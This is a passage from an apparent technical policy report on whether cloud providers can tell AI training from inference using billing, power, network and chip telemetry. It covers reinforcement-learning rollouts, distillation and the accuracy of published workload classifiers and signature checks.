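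Generation does not always take up most of the time. When Gholipour and colleagues tested workloads based on real user requests, which had shorter answers, generation took 49% of the time, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports over 80% for coding but only about 30% to 40% for some video-understanding tasks. A video task can have a long input, which the model can process all at once, using the chip efficiently, and a short answer, with few tokens to generate one by one. Something similar may explain the even split for Qwen-CUA, which reads screenshots and mostly responds with short actions.

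Better software can change the share even when the model and task stay the same. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) models a system with separate pools as a pipeline that runs at the speed of its slower half:

overall speed = the lower of (update speed × share of chips updating) and (generation speed × share of chips generating)

Each stage's speed here is the speed it would reach if it had all the chips. With eight accelerators, an existing system called AReaL worked best with two generating attempts and six updating the model. Attempts at the same task begin with the same text. AReaL processed that text once during generation, but repeated the work for every attempt during updates. *AREAL-DTA* removed much of this repetition. The best split became five generating and three updating, which raised generation's share of the chips from 25% to 63%. The result was the same for models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion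 parameters.

A provider could not apply a standard correction, such as assuming that rollouts take four times as many accelerator-hours as updates. The correct multiple could range from below one to more than ten, depending on the task, the length of the answers and the software.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use inference to make training material outside reinforcement learning. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord describes how a developer could have a model write large amounts of high-quality text by thinking for longer than usual, then pre-train a new model on that text. The developer could also have a model read the existing training data and discard below-average documents. Both methods run inference in order to train a new model. In the second, the model may output only a score for each document, and the new model need not train on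 any text it generates.

In distillation, inference can take more compute than the weight updates because the teacher is usually larger than the student. One task in *RSIBench-Infra* uses a teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The teacher needs about 2 × 32 = 64 billion operations to score a token, and the student needs about 6 × 8 = 48 billion to learn from it. The mechanism definition would therefore leave out more than half of this compute.

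Casper and colleagues would also include the computation used to train the teacher model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1. Accounting guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would allow the same omission. This omission mainly affects totals for individual models. A provider that adds up everything a customer does will count the teacher's training anyway, as long as it took place at the same provider and within the same period.

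The developer may instead buy the teacher's output from another company. For example, a startup might pay for millions of answers from a commercial model and train its own model on them. Generating those answers is ordinary serving for the seller but part of development for the startup, and Casper and colleagues would count it as development. But the startup's cloud provider would see only the training on the answers, while the seller's provider would see inference for one more customer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes distillation from a stronger model's reasoning as a standard way to make smaller, cheaper models.

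### Experiments, evaluation and research agents

A failed training experiment is training by mechanism because it changes a model's parameters, even if the developer then deletes the model. It is also training by purpose if the developer learned something from it. But developers often leave such work out of their published figures. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 accelerator-hours for the training that led directly to the released model. That figure excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the inference used for translation. A cloud bill would include all of these if they ran on rented machines, so the provider's total could be much higher than the developer's without either being wrong.

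Evaluation usually means running a model on test questions, which changes no parameters, but it still contributes to development when the developer uses the results to choose between versions. Casper and colleagues would exempt tests that serve only to reduce risks to society, such as checks for dangerous knowledge, because counting them could discourage developers from running them. Since the same test can reveal a danger and help improve a model, they would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that others can audit. A provider cannot tell from chip activity which purpose a test serves.

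AI agents that do research inside a company raise a similar problem. Running an agent is inference, but any training experiment it starts is weight-update work. Whether the agent counts as training under the purpose definition depends on its task. Of the 20 tasks in *RSIBench-Infra*, 16 concern making inference faster and four concern training. An agent that makes a chatbot cheaper to serve is not obviously helping to make a model, but the same improvement might speed up rollouts. Anthropic's estimate for AI-driven research suggests that these cases could involve a substantial amount of compute.

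The recipient definition avoids some of these questions because the output of all three activities stays with the developer. It has the opposite fault of including too much. If the developer's lawyers use its model to draft contracts, that output also stays with the developer, even though drafting contracts has nothing to do with making a model.

### User conversations that become training data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a program, and six months later the developer trains a new model on the conversation. Generating the answer took about 2N operations per token and training on it takes about 6N, the same as generating and training on a rollout with a model of the same size. The compute for the original answer was used for serving, but it also helped to produce the new model.

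If a customer later trains a model on its saved conversations, a strict purpose definition would reclassify the computation that produced them as training. This would be hard to administer, because a provider would have to revise old totals whenever a customer decided to reuse its records. It is better to classify computation by its purpose at the time, so that the conversation counts as inference and only the later updates count as training. That could leave a loophole for a developer who gives away a product mainly to collect training data, although the developer would need real users to exploit it.

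### Which definition fits customer checks

The mechanism definition is the only one a provider could hope to apply without relying on the customer's word. Updating parameters is a different calculation from generating text, and the difference may show up in telemetry. The provider would not need to know the customer's purpose. Where generation and updates alternate on the same accelerators, as at DeepSeek, the provider would have to measure often enough to detect each switch.

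A provider cannot observe a job's purpose in the same way, because the same model running on the same software can produce a rollout, a synthetic textbook or an answer to a customer. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers cannot currently verify details such as which data a job uses without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggest asking customers to declare what their jobs are for and checking whether the measurements fit. This check could expose a customer who claims to be serving a model while running large updates, but it would be much less effective against one who describes rollouts as serving.

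For customer checks, the deciding factor is nevertheless the purpose of the computation. Egan and Heim wanted to identify the companies that build the most capable models, and Reflection's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 accelerators are clearly relevant to that. A count of weight-update work alone would cover only about 1,600 to 2,100 of those accelerators. It would also let a developer expand the uncounted work without limit. If a developer trains on the same number of tokens but generates four times as many to choose from, the total rises from 8N to 14N operations per token trained on, while the counted part stays at 6N.

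The recipient definition comes closer to the purpose definition, and a provider can observe part of what the recipient definition requires. Providers already measure data entering and leaving their clusters, and Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to exchange little with the outside world. Reinforcement learning for agents weakens this signal. During training, Qwen-CUA operated up to 2,000 simulated computers on separate machines, which sent it screenshots and received its actions. If those machines were outside the provider's network, the traffic could resemble that of a product with users. The definition also misclassifies some customers. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its own staff keeps all the output, so it would appear to be training.

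For these reasons, development compute is the right quantity for customer checks, but weight-update work is the part a provider can most likely measure. Nearly all weight-update work is development, so it gives a minimum for development compute, and the customer's total compute gives a maximum. For Beam's reinforcement learning, the minimum would be 16% to 20% of the accelerator-hours. The provider would need information from the customer to classify the rest.

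## What training and inference look like from outside

A provider can find weight-update work only in data it holds or could collect. That data ranges from bills to, in principle, the customer's code, though providers normally examine far less than that. Between those extremes, training and serving leave different traces in the data, but the traces overlap more than the definitions of the two suggest.

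### Levels of provider data

Heim and colleagues divide the technical data into four levels. They interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several to learn what providers already collect. The last column of the table covers "bare-metal" rentals, in which the customer installs and controls all the software on the machine, including the operating system.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What remains on bare machines |
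|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes | All of it |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Generally | Most of it |
| Node (one machine) | Activity of each accelerator's cores and memory | Some do | Little that the provider can trust |
| Workload | Code, training data, model settings | No | None |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine basic readings that Nvidia's management software offers for each chip at the node level: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way over the chip's connection to the rest of the machine. Rahman and Tajdari took these readings once a second without measurably slowing the job. Collecting more detailed readings can slow jobs too much for a provider to do it continuously.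 An earlier monitoring system used a debugging tool that made jobs take between 13 and 54 times as long.

Heim and colleagues also consider two kinds of data that providers do not normally gather. Counters inside the chip can show how many operations it performs in each number format, but collecting these counts for an individual customer would be unusual, and the provider's terms would have to allow it. In theory, a provider could also watch whether the parameters in memory change, which is almost the definition of training, but no current tool does this.

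Providers' contracts typically let them inspect a customer's code and data only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it.

On a bare machine, the provider also loses most node-level readings. The customer could pass them on, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's counters. A customer could also replay readings from an innocent job while running a different one. The provider is left with power and network traffic, which it can measure from outside the machine. But colocation data centres, which lease space and computing to several companies, often have little information about the power use of individual racks or servers, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino,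 Willard and colleagues, 2026).

Monfared and colleagues tested a substitute for counters in which a monitor sends the chip a computing puzzle and times the reply. A slow reply suggests that another job is using the chip or filling its memory. This could help a provider check how busy a bare machine is, but either training or inference could be keeping the chip busy.

### The signature of a training step

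A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser step, and a job may repeat it many thousands of times. For *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded each chip's power about ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward pass.

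Power also fell sharply whenever a job saved a checkpoint (a stored copy of the model), because calculation largely stopped. By default, these jobs saved a checkpoint after every four updates. In a long pre-training run, checkpoints and the resulting drops in power would be much less frequent.

The optimiser step causes a brief, deep dip in the chip's power draw. The step reads and rewrites large amounts of data but does little arithmetic with it, so the chip spends most of that time waiting for memory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They found that this dip, more than anything else, made training recognisable.

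However, they recorded for five seconds at a time and set up the jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large run, updates may be further apart, and a five-second sample could fall between two of them. A sensor that takes one reading a second could also miss the dip.

Training needs more memory than inference for the same model. Besides the parameters, the chips hold a gradient for each parameter (the direction and amount by which to change it), the optimiser's running averages, and results from the forward pass that the backward pass needs. In a common setup, each parameter takes 2 bytes, its gradient another 2, and its optimiser data 12. Training a model with 8 billion parameters then takes 128 GB, not counting the forward-pass results, while the parameters alone take 16 GB.

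A provider can't identify training from full memory alone, because serving software often reserves most of a chip's memory in advance to store intermediate results for users' conversations. Training software can also reduce the memory each chip needs by dividing the gradients and optimiser data among many chips or moving them to the machine's ordinary memory, as Vercellino and colleagues' software does. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so most of the gradients aren't needed. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also looked at how memory use changed in the first 30 seconds of a job and how long it took to level off.

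The network signal comes from how developers divide large training jobs. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train on different examples. Before each update, the groups must combine their gradients, or the copies would diverge. With 16-bit numbers, the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model come to 64 GB for each copy at every step.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses gradient exchange to follow training jobs on a commercial platform without access to customers' code. The system reads network switch records of each transfer's time, source, destination, size and duration. It first groups chips that communicate with each other into jobs, then distinguishes two kinds of traffic within each job. When a model's layers are spread over several machines, the machines pass small messages of constant size throughout a step. Gradient exchange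 produces larger transfers of varying sizes at the end of the step, so the system can use each burst of them to identify when a step ends.

From one minute of traffic, the system correctly identified 19 jobs on 2,880 chips. For a job on 1,024 chips, it reconstructed the timing of the steps to within 0.3% of the training software's records. This is strong evidence that switch data can reveal the timing of training steps, and a provider would still have that data for bare machines. But the platform existed for training, so the system did not have to determine whether a job was training. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on inference traffic.

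### Prefill, decode and user demand

Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, the same kind of calculation as a forward pass in training. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of its time fetching parameters and stored results from memory. *AIMeter* (2025) measured both phases for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A800 and found that peak power was nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode.

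Decode usually lasts much longer than prefill and, according to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), accounts for nearly all the energy of inference. But this depends on the product. When Wang and colleagues gave an H200 prompts of 2,048 tokens and asked for answers of 128, power stayed within a few per cent of the chip's 700-watt limit. A service that summarises long documents could therefore draw as much power as a training job, and as steadily.

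The power demand of serving also depends on when users send requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes serving chips as switching rapidly between prefill, decode and idle, so a data centre's total demand depends on how many switch at the same moment. Because users act independently, the peaks on different servers partly cancel out. Training chips all follow the same cycle, so their peaks coincide. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements by Patel and colleagues in Microsoft's data centres, where training left about 3% of power capacity unused and inference about 21%.

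Heim and colleagues expected the activity of a chip's cores to be roughly constant in training and variable in inference. Recordings by Wang and colleagues only partly support this. The researchers replayed real request patterns to a 32-billion-parameter model on two H200s. When requests came in bursts, the pair's combined power swung between about 280 and 1,100 watts. When requests came steadily, both chips stayed near their limits throughout the test, apart from a few short dips. The fine-tuning jobs also had regular drops in power. Variable power is therefore better evidence of uneven demand than of inference, and inference for a popular product with a queue of requests may draw quite steady power.

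Inference can also make the power draw of several chips rise and fall together. When chips in one machine share a model, they work on each token together, and Wang and colleagues found that their power changes largely coincided during serving. To distinguish training, a provider would have to look for synchrony across many machines, which independent users are less likely to produce.

Serving can also involve heavy traffic between machines. Some services run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and pass each request's stored results from one group to the other. A large model may also not fit in one machine. At 16-bit precision, Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam model takes up about 1,000 GB, while a machine with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. Traffic between machines is therefore weak evidence of training by itself. Large exchanges at regular intervals among the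 same machines are better evidence.

### The threefold energy claim

Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training also takes three times the energy, and that no attempt to disguise it can remove the difference.

The ratio of operations is about right for ordinary training, but the ratio for LoRA is lower because the backward pass need not calculate gradients for the fixed parameters. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, LoRA takes between two and three times the operations of a forward pass.

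The step from operations to energy is weaker because it assumes that an operation uses the same energy in both cases. In decode, much of the energy goes into fetching parameters from memory, and requests that the chip handles together share each fetch. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) also reports that serving software settings significantly affect both power and energy per token.

Wang and colleagues' data show how large the effect is. They served six models, with an average size of 10 billion parameters, on three types of chip. For training, they fitted a formula to fine-tuning runs on H200s:

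energy per token in joules = 0.1147 + 0.0216 × billions of parameters

This gives about 0.33 joules for a 10-billion-parameter model.

| Work | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Generation, one request at a time | 3.9 joules |
| Fine-tuning, 10 billion parameters | 0.33 joules |
| Generation, up to 256 requests at once | 0.088 joules |

By this comparison, generation used about 12 times as much energy per token as training in the first case, and about a quarter as much in the last. The comparison is rough because the formula covers a memory-saving form of LoRA that used more energy than the other fine-tuning methods, and the serving figures include older chips. But these differences are unlikely to explain a 45-fold change between two ways of running the same six models.

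Even if the ratio were always three, a provider could not use it directly, because it can measure power and time but does not know how many tokens a customer's chips have processed. Wang and colleagues found that once a chip is near its power limit, additional work makes the job longer but hardly raises the power. A job that needs three times the energy may therefore run three times as long at the same power, and a provider would have no reason to find its length suspicious. The Microsoft measurements imply that power peaks at about 97% of capacity for training and 79% for inference, a ratio of 1.2.

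The argument is more useful against a developer who is trying to hide training. Updating a model on a given number of tokens takes a certain amount of computation, which the developer has to do somewhere. Mixing training with inference makes it harder to notice but also slows it down.

### Why rollouts are the hard case

Chips that only generate rollouts perform no backward pass, so they show none of the signs of a training step. Even with perfect measurements of those chips, an observer could identify their work only as inference.

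Wang and colleagues, Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not list rollouts among the jobs they recorded. Possible clues to rollouts therefore come mostly from how reinforcement-learning systems work, and they have less support than the training signals above.

The most promising clue is the transfer of new parameters to the generating chips after each update. For a model the size of Beam, each copy is about 1,000 GB at 16-bit precision. Much less data goes back. The 250 million tokens that Kimi-K2 generated for one training step would come to about 1 GB of text, at roughly four characters per token. A provider could look for large, repeated transfers from one group of machines to another, with small transfers back.

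A commercial service also loads complete sets of parameters when it adds a server or releases a new version, but it has no reason to do so after every training step. The frequency of loading should therefore help to distinguish it from training. Heim and colleagues' idea of monitoring parameters in memory would also work here, if it ever became possible, because the parameters on the generating chips change with each transfer.

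A developer using LoRA might not need such large transfers, because the system could send only the small additional matrices. If generation and updates alternate on the same chips, as at DeepSeek, the new parameters may not cross the network between machines at all. The provider would then have to look for the backward pass on those chips instead.

Even small transfers between machines could help a provider see which machines belong to the same job. Jiang and colleagues' system groups machines that exchange data into one job. If it did the same in reinforcement learning, it would group the machines that generate outputs with those that update the model. The provider could find gradient exchange in one part of the group and then ask the customer about the rest. For Beam, this could add the 80% to 84% of chips that a count of weight-update work leaves out.

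Jiang and colleagues did not test this extension of the method. It could also group separate jobs together, because a training cluster may send a finished model to the machines that serve it, and many unrelated jobs may use the same storage system. The provider would need to see repeated exchanges over many steps before treating two clusters as one job. The method also fails if the customer generates rollouts at one provider and updates the model at another, although each provider might notice large, regular transfers to or from the outside.

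Missing user traffic is weaker evidence. A service generating a million tokens of text a second would send out only about 4 MB a second. Ordinary backups or software downloads could easily exceed that, so the provider would have to look at the number and pattern of connections as well as the volume. Even if it found no users, it couldn't tell whether the customer was, for example, generating rollouts or processing its own documents overnight. Reinforcement learning for agents can also produce outside traffic, as Qwen-CUA's simulated computers could.

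The shape of the load may also help separate training from inference. Chips that finish short attempts early wait for the others, so power would probably start high, tail off and rise again with the next batch, regardless of the time of day. The study by He and colleagues measured the waiting but not the power. The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues' serving tests, in which a program kept a fixed number of requests running. Many of the requests started and finished together, and power rose and fell with each new group. But most of those tests fixed the length of every answer, which makes the cycle more regular than it would be with rollouts. Systems that keep generating during updates would smooth the cycle out further.

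### Clues in what the customer buys

Some customers' use is easy to classify without telemetry. In a managed inference service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider runs the model and usually charges by the token. The customer sends prompts and receives answers, and has no access to the chips. The provider knows this computation is inference because its own software performs it. It also knows that a job is training when a customer pays it to fine-tune a model.

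Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of compute providers. A provider that both rents out chips and sells access to ready-made models could record the two separately instead of in one total. The provider still could not tell from these records what the models' outputs are for, because a customer may buy them as training data for its own model.

The type of chip can also help distinguish training from inference. Some companies make chips specifically for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia. If a chip cannot practically run a backward pass, the provider can rule out weight updates on it, but not other training work such as generating rollouts. Most of the accelerators that large developers rent, such as the H100, can do both training and inference.

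The arrangement of the machines is a less certain clue. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. A customer with many small groups of machines in different regions, and no fast links between them, is poorly equipped for one. If the number of machines also rises and falls with the working day, the customer is probably serving users. But separate groups of machines are also suitable for generating rollouts, since each attempt can run independently.

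A provider could use these clues to decide which customers to measure more closely. For example, it would have little reason to collect detailed telemetry on a customer who only buys model outputs from a managed service.

### The privacy cost of finer data

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings as content-agnostic, because none of them gives access to a customer's code, data or parameters. One power reading per second probably reveals little about what a user typed, but it may reveal when a company is busy and how intensively it is using its chips. Heim and colleagues warn that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

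Network records can also reveal how a customer divides a model among machines. Customers on the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied keep this and their other job settings private. For five jobs whose settings the researchers could check, the system recovered how each pair of chips was sharing the work, with no errors. This information is useful for fixing faults, but it is also commercially valuable because it shows how a company trains its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves, so some of their cloud customers are also their competitors.

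High-speed physical measurements carry the greatest risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered the structure and parameters of models from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Those attacks used different methods, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not show that their own recordings would allow anything similar. Their detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many readings, about 39,000 a second. A provider could therefore collect much less data than they did, although this is still far more detailed than one reading a second.

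A provider could reduce the risk by analysing the readings on the machine and keeping only a label and a total for each hour. It would then have less evidence to show a regulator if a customer disputed the label. Heim and colleagues say providers should specify in their terms what data they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. In some countries, a provider that collected personal data for maintenance may also need a new legal basis to use it for customer checks.

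Heim and colleagues suggest confidential computing as a longer-term option, in which the chip isolates a job from the owner of the machine and can issue proof of certain facts about it. A customer might then prove how much training it had done without showing the provider its code. This approach is not yet established in large commercial systems, and Monfared and colleagues point to several successful attacks on the hardware it relies on.

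## How accurately classifiers tell training from inference

In laboratory tests, classifiers label training and inference correctly about 97% to 98% of the time, using either a chip's own readings or the current in its power cables. Researchers have run these tests on at most eight chips at once, often for only a few minutes, and apparently never on reinforcement learning. The scores are therefore good evidence that training produces a recognisable pattern in these measurements, but much weaker evidence of how often a provider would mislabel a real customer's work.

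### Early work at MIT

Some early research on workload classification aimed to make computing centres more efficient. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster at MIT and invited others to identify which of 26 neural network designs each job was using. Each recording covered 60 seconds of one chip's activity, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. Their best method identified the right design for 93% of test recordings from the middle of a job but only 82% of those from the first minute, perhaps because chips load data in much the same way whatever the model. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), compared six simple ways of condensing the recordings for the same task.

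This work showed that a minute of coarse readings can reveal quite a lot about what a chip is running. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so it did not test whether a classifier can separate training from inference. It also did not test whether one can separate AI from other computing, although later papers sometimes cite it for that.

### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took their nine readings once a second. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The training jobs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, and the inference jobs included DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models. The whole collection took about 65 hours, an average of under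 three minutes per job.

The researchers cut each job into 30-second windows and turned each window into 166 numbers. Some are simple, such as the average power, while others describe change over time, such as how fast memory use grows or how closely the power draw resembles its values a few seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labels the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers to produce a label, and the window gets the most common one.

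The forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and mislabelled 3.06% of inference and other non-training windows as training (its false-positive rate).

The less training a customer does, the less a provider could trust a "training" label. Most of the test jobs were training, and 97.4% of the windows the forest labelled as training really were. If only 100 of a customer's 1,000 windows were training, the forest would catch about 99 of them at the same error rates and mislabel about 28 of the other 900, so only 78% of its "training" labels would be right. A provider could reduce the false alarms by raising the probability threshold for labelling a window as training, but the forest would then miss more real training.

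The length of the window had little effect on accuracy, which was 98.15% with five seconds of readings and between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

A provider could not identify training just by its high number of operations per byte fetched from memory, because other work can have a similar ratio. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100, including image recognition and prefill, and 101 of them (35%) fell inside the range for training. A linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 166 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, reached only 89.8%. In the version they would deploy, the step that separates training from inference uses only the pattern over time, not absolute levels of power and memory.

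They also checked the chip's own power reading against a smart plug at the wall. Across 13 ordinary workloads on one desktop computer, each extra watt in the chip's reading corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the plug. This supports the reliability of that reading, but the other eight readings had no such check.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% figure as a result for ordinary work, but it almost certainly includes disguised jobs. The calculation used 1,396 of the 1,404 jobs, and they had deliberately disguised the training in 421 of those jobs. On new runs of ordinary workloads, a forest built from all nine GPU models made no errors. When a customer disguises training, detection can fall, to 43% in their worst case.

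More detailed readings have not yet produced a better test. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the debugging tool that slows jobs at least 13-fold. Rahman and Tajdari report that *Wave* used 24 of the tool's counters and identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. *Wave* was distinguishing one family of inference from another rather than training from inference, so its lower score does not mean that the counters are less informative.

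Monfared and colleagues use timed puzzles that measure how busy a chip is, not what kind of job it is running. When they ran the puzzles beside language models answering prompts, larger models delayed the puzzle replies more. In one test on an H100, they filled 60 GB of the chip's memory with puzzle data. The reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when that data was in the host computer's memory, and a 72-billion-parameter model was large enough to push some of the data there. They did not run the puzzles beside training, and they leave error rates to future work.

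### How the choice of test data changes the score

Researchers build a classifier from some recordings and test it on others, and its score depends heavily on how they divide the recordings. Rahman and Tajdari used 30-second windows that started every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. If they had assigned windows at random, the test set would have contained near copies of the examples used to build the classifier. They avoided this by assigning all the windows from a run to the same set.

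Tang and colleagues do not report taking a similar precaution. They had over 18,000 recordings from at most 3,430 jobs, because a job on several chips produces one recording per chip. They used 80% of the recordings to build the classifier and 20% to test it. If recordings from the same job ended up in both sets, the 93% figure is too high.

Keeping runs together does not make the test workloads unfamiliar. Most programs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection ran several times, so when one run was in the test, other runs of the same program had usually helped to build the forest. They therefore also held out whole workloads, and then whole models of GPU:

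| What the forest had no examples of | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The particular run | 98.2% |
| The workload (ordinary workloads only) | 97.6% |
| The GPU model, with the other eight as examples | at least 99.4% |
| The data-centre GPU, with one other data-centre GPU as the example | above 90% |
| The data-centre GPU, with one consumer GPU as the example | often below 50% |

Surprisingly, the score is higher for an unfamiliar GPU than for an unfamiliar run. One reason is probably that the first row includes disguised training. Another is that the other eight GPUs had often run the same programs, so only the hardware was new. The forest even did better on the laptop chip after learning from the other eight (100%) than after learning from that chip alone (95%), presumably because it had more examples.

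A provider knows which chips it owns but not which programs its customers will run, so the 97.6% is the most relevant of these figures. It may still overstate accuracy, because the inference jobs included several sizes of the same Qwen model, and holding out one size would leave similar models among the examples the classifier learned from. The test also never pairs an unfamiliar chip with an unfamiliar program, as would happen when customers run new software on a new generation of hardware.

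### Current in the power cables

Gargiulo and Kulp used only one signal, the current flowing to a single H200, but measured it far more often than once a second. Their dataset has 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work. The AI recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times in each of its settings, so splitting the recordings randomly into training and test sets would have been very misleading. They instead kept all recordings of a given model in the same set. Their random forest scored 97% on models that were not in its training set. Labelling every recording as training would have scored 55%.

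The forest assigned each recording one of three labels (training, inference or non-AI), and its overall accuracy does not determine the false-positive rate. An accuracy of 97% means about 28 errors in 930 recordings. The false-positive rate for inference would be about 16% if all 28 were inference recordings labelled as training, and zero if none were.

The inference recordings are also unusual because in all of them the chip only processed whole prompts, as in prefill, and never generated an answer. This made the test harder in one respect, because prefill resembles the forward pass of training. Gargiulo and Kulp also used the same batch size for training and inference so that the recordings would differ only in the task. But the test left out decode, usually the longer part of serving. Every job also ran in a continuous loop, without the gaps that occur when users stop sending requests.

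In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) repeated the analysis on the same recordings and reached only 90.8% accuracy. He used 25 measurements per recording instead of 30, and about 200,000 readings a second instead of nearly 10 million. The lower sampling rate probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp still scored about 95% when they reduced their own data to a similar rate. The six-point shortfall in an independent attempt is a reason to treat 97% as the upper end of what the method achieves.

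Kimpson then applied the rebuilt forest to his own recordings of a much smaller model on an H200. It labelled every window of ordinary training as training, along with 2.4% of the prefill windows and none of the decode windows. This is a good result, because the forest was built without examples of decode and the two sets of recordings differed in several ways. A second forest, which he built with examples of disguised training added, labelled every prefill window as training. A provider that makes its classifier harder to fool may therefore start to mislabel customers who are doing nothing unusual.

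These results also show why an average false-positive rate can mislead. The second forest always classified decode correctly and prefill incorrectly. The 3.06% in Rahman and Tajdari's study may have a similar cause. They had 56 non-training workloads, and a forest that always mislabelled the same two and no others would have a false-positive rate of roughly 3%. Cloud customers often run the same few programs for months. The error rate for such a customer could be close to zero or close to 100%, and collecting more windows would not correct it.

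### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson's main experiment uses no examples of training. It tests what Kimpson calls a signature check, in which a chip's operator first declares what the chip will run. An inspector records the chip doing that work and keeps the recordings as a signature, then monitors the chip and raises an alarm when its current stops resembling the signature. Heim and colleagues suggest a looser version of the same idea, in which providers ask customers what their jobs are for and then check whether the measurements fit.

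He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was prefill and decode for a language model with 168 million parameters, plus time when the chip was idle. He trained an algorithm called an isolation forest to recognize this work. It repeatedly divides the recorded windows at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate one window from all the others. An unusual window takes fewer divisions, so it gets a higher score. He set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

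The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

A provider would not want to investigate every flagged window, so Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

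That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours. For comparison, Kimpson ran a conventional classifier on the same day's recordings, using labelled examples of training from the same chip:

| Work on the test day | Hours | Alarms from the signature check | Alarms from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode (declared) | 0.475 | 0 | 3 |
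| Idle (declared) | 8.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-AI computing (undeclared) | 0.95 | 4 | 0 |

Less than half an hour of decode is too little to establish a false-alarm rate. With no alarms in that time, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is still 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for a single chip. The test day included no prefill.

The last row shows the main difference between the methods. The signature check raised only four alarms on non-AI computing, but together they lasted for 99.8% of the time. These alarms were correct because nobody had declared that work. An alarm means the chip is doing something undeclared, which could be training, a physics simulation or a new version of the customer's own product. The check also flagged every window of a job that did all the calculations of training but discarded each update. A provider that wants to know how much a customer trains would still need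 a way to tell which alarms come from training.

The inspector must also record every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged 100% of the prefill, which is an easy mistake to notice. A less obvious one occurred when he left prefill and idle time out of the recordings that defined the signature, but kept idle time in those that set the threshold. Idle windows then had high scores, which raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson recommends testing such a monitor regularly with known training.

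Signatures may also need frequent renewal. When the signature included several sessions, decode looked much the same over the five days of recording. But a signature taken from about four minutes of a single session flagged 29% of decode on other days.

The signature check would suit a customer who runs one stable service much better than a typical customer of a large cloud. Customers often change their models, software and prompts, and each change could require a new recording. Kimpson tested one small model and did not measure how the recording work grows as a customer declares more things. A customer would also have to accept that any undeclared job, even an innocent one, might lead to questions.

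### Power at the data centre's meter

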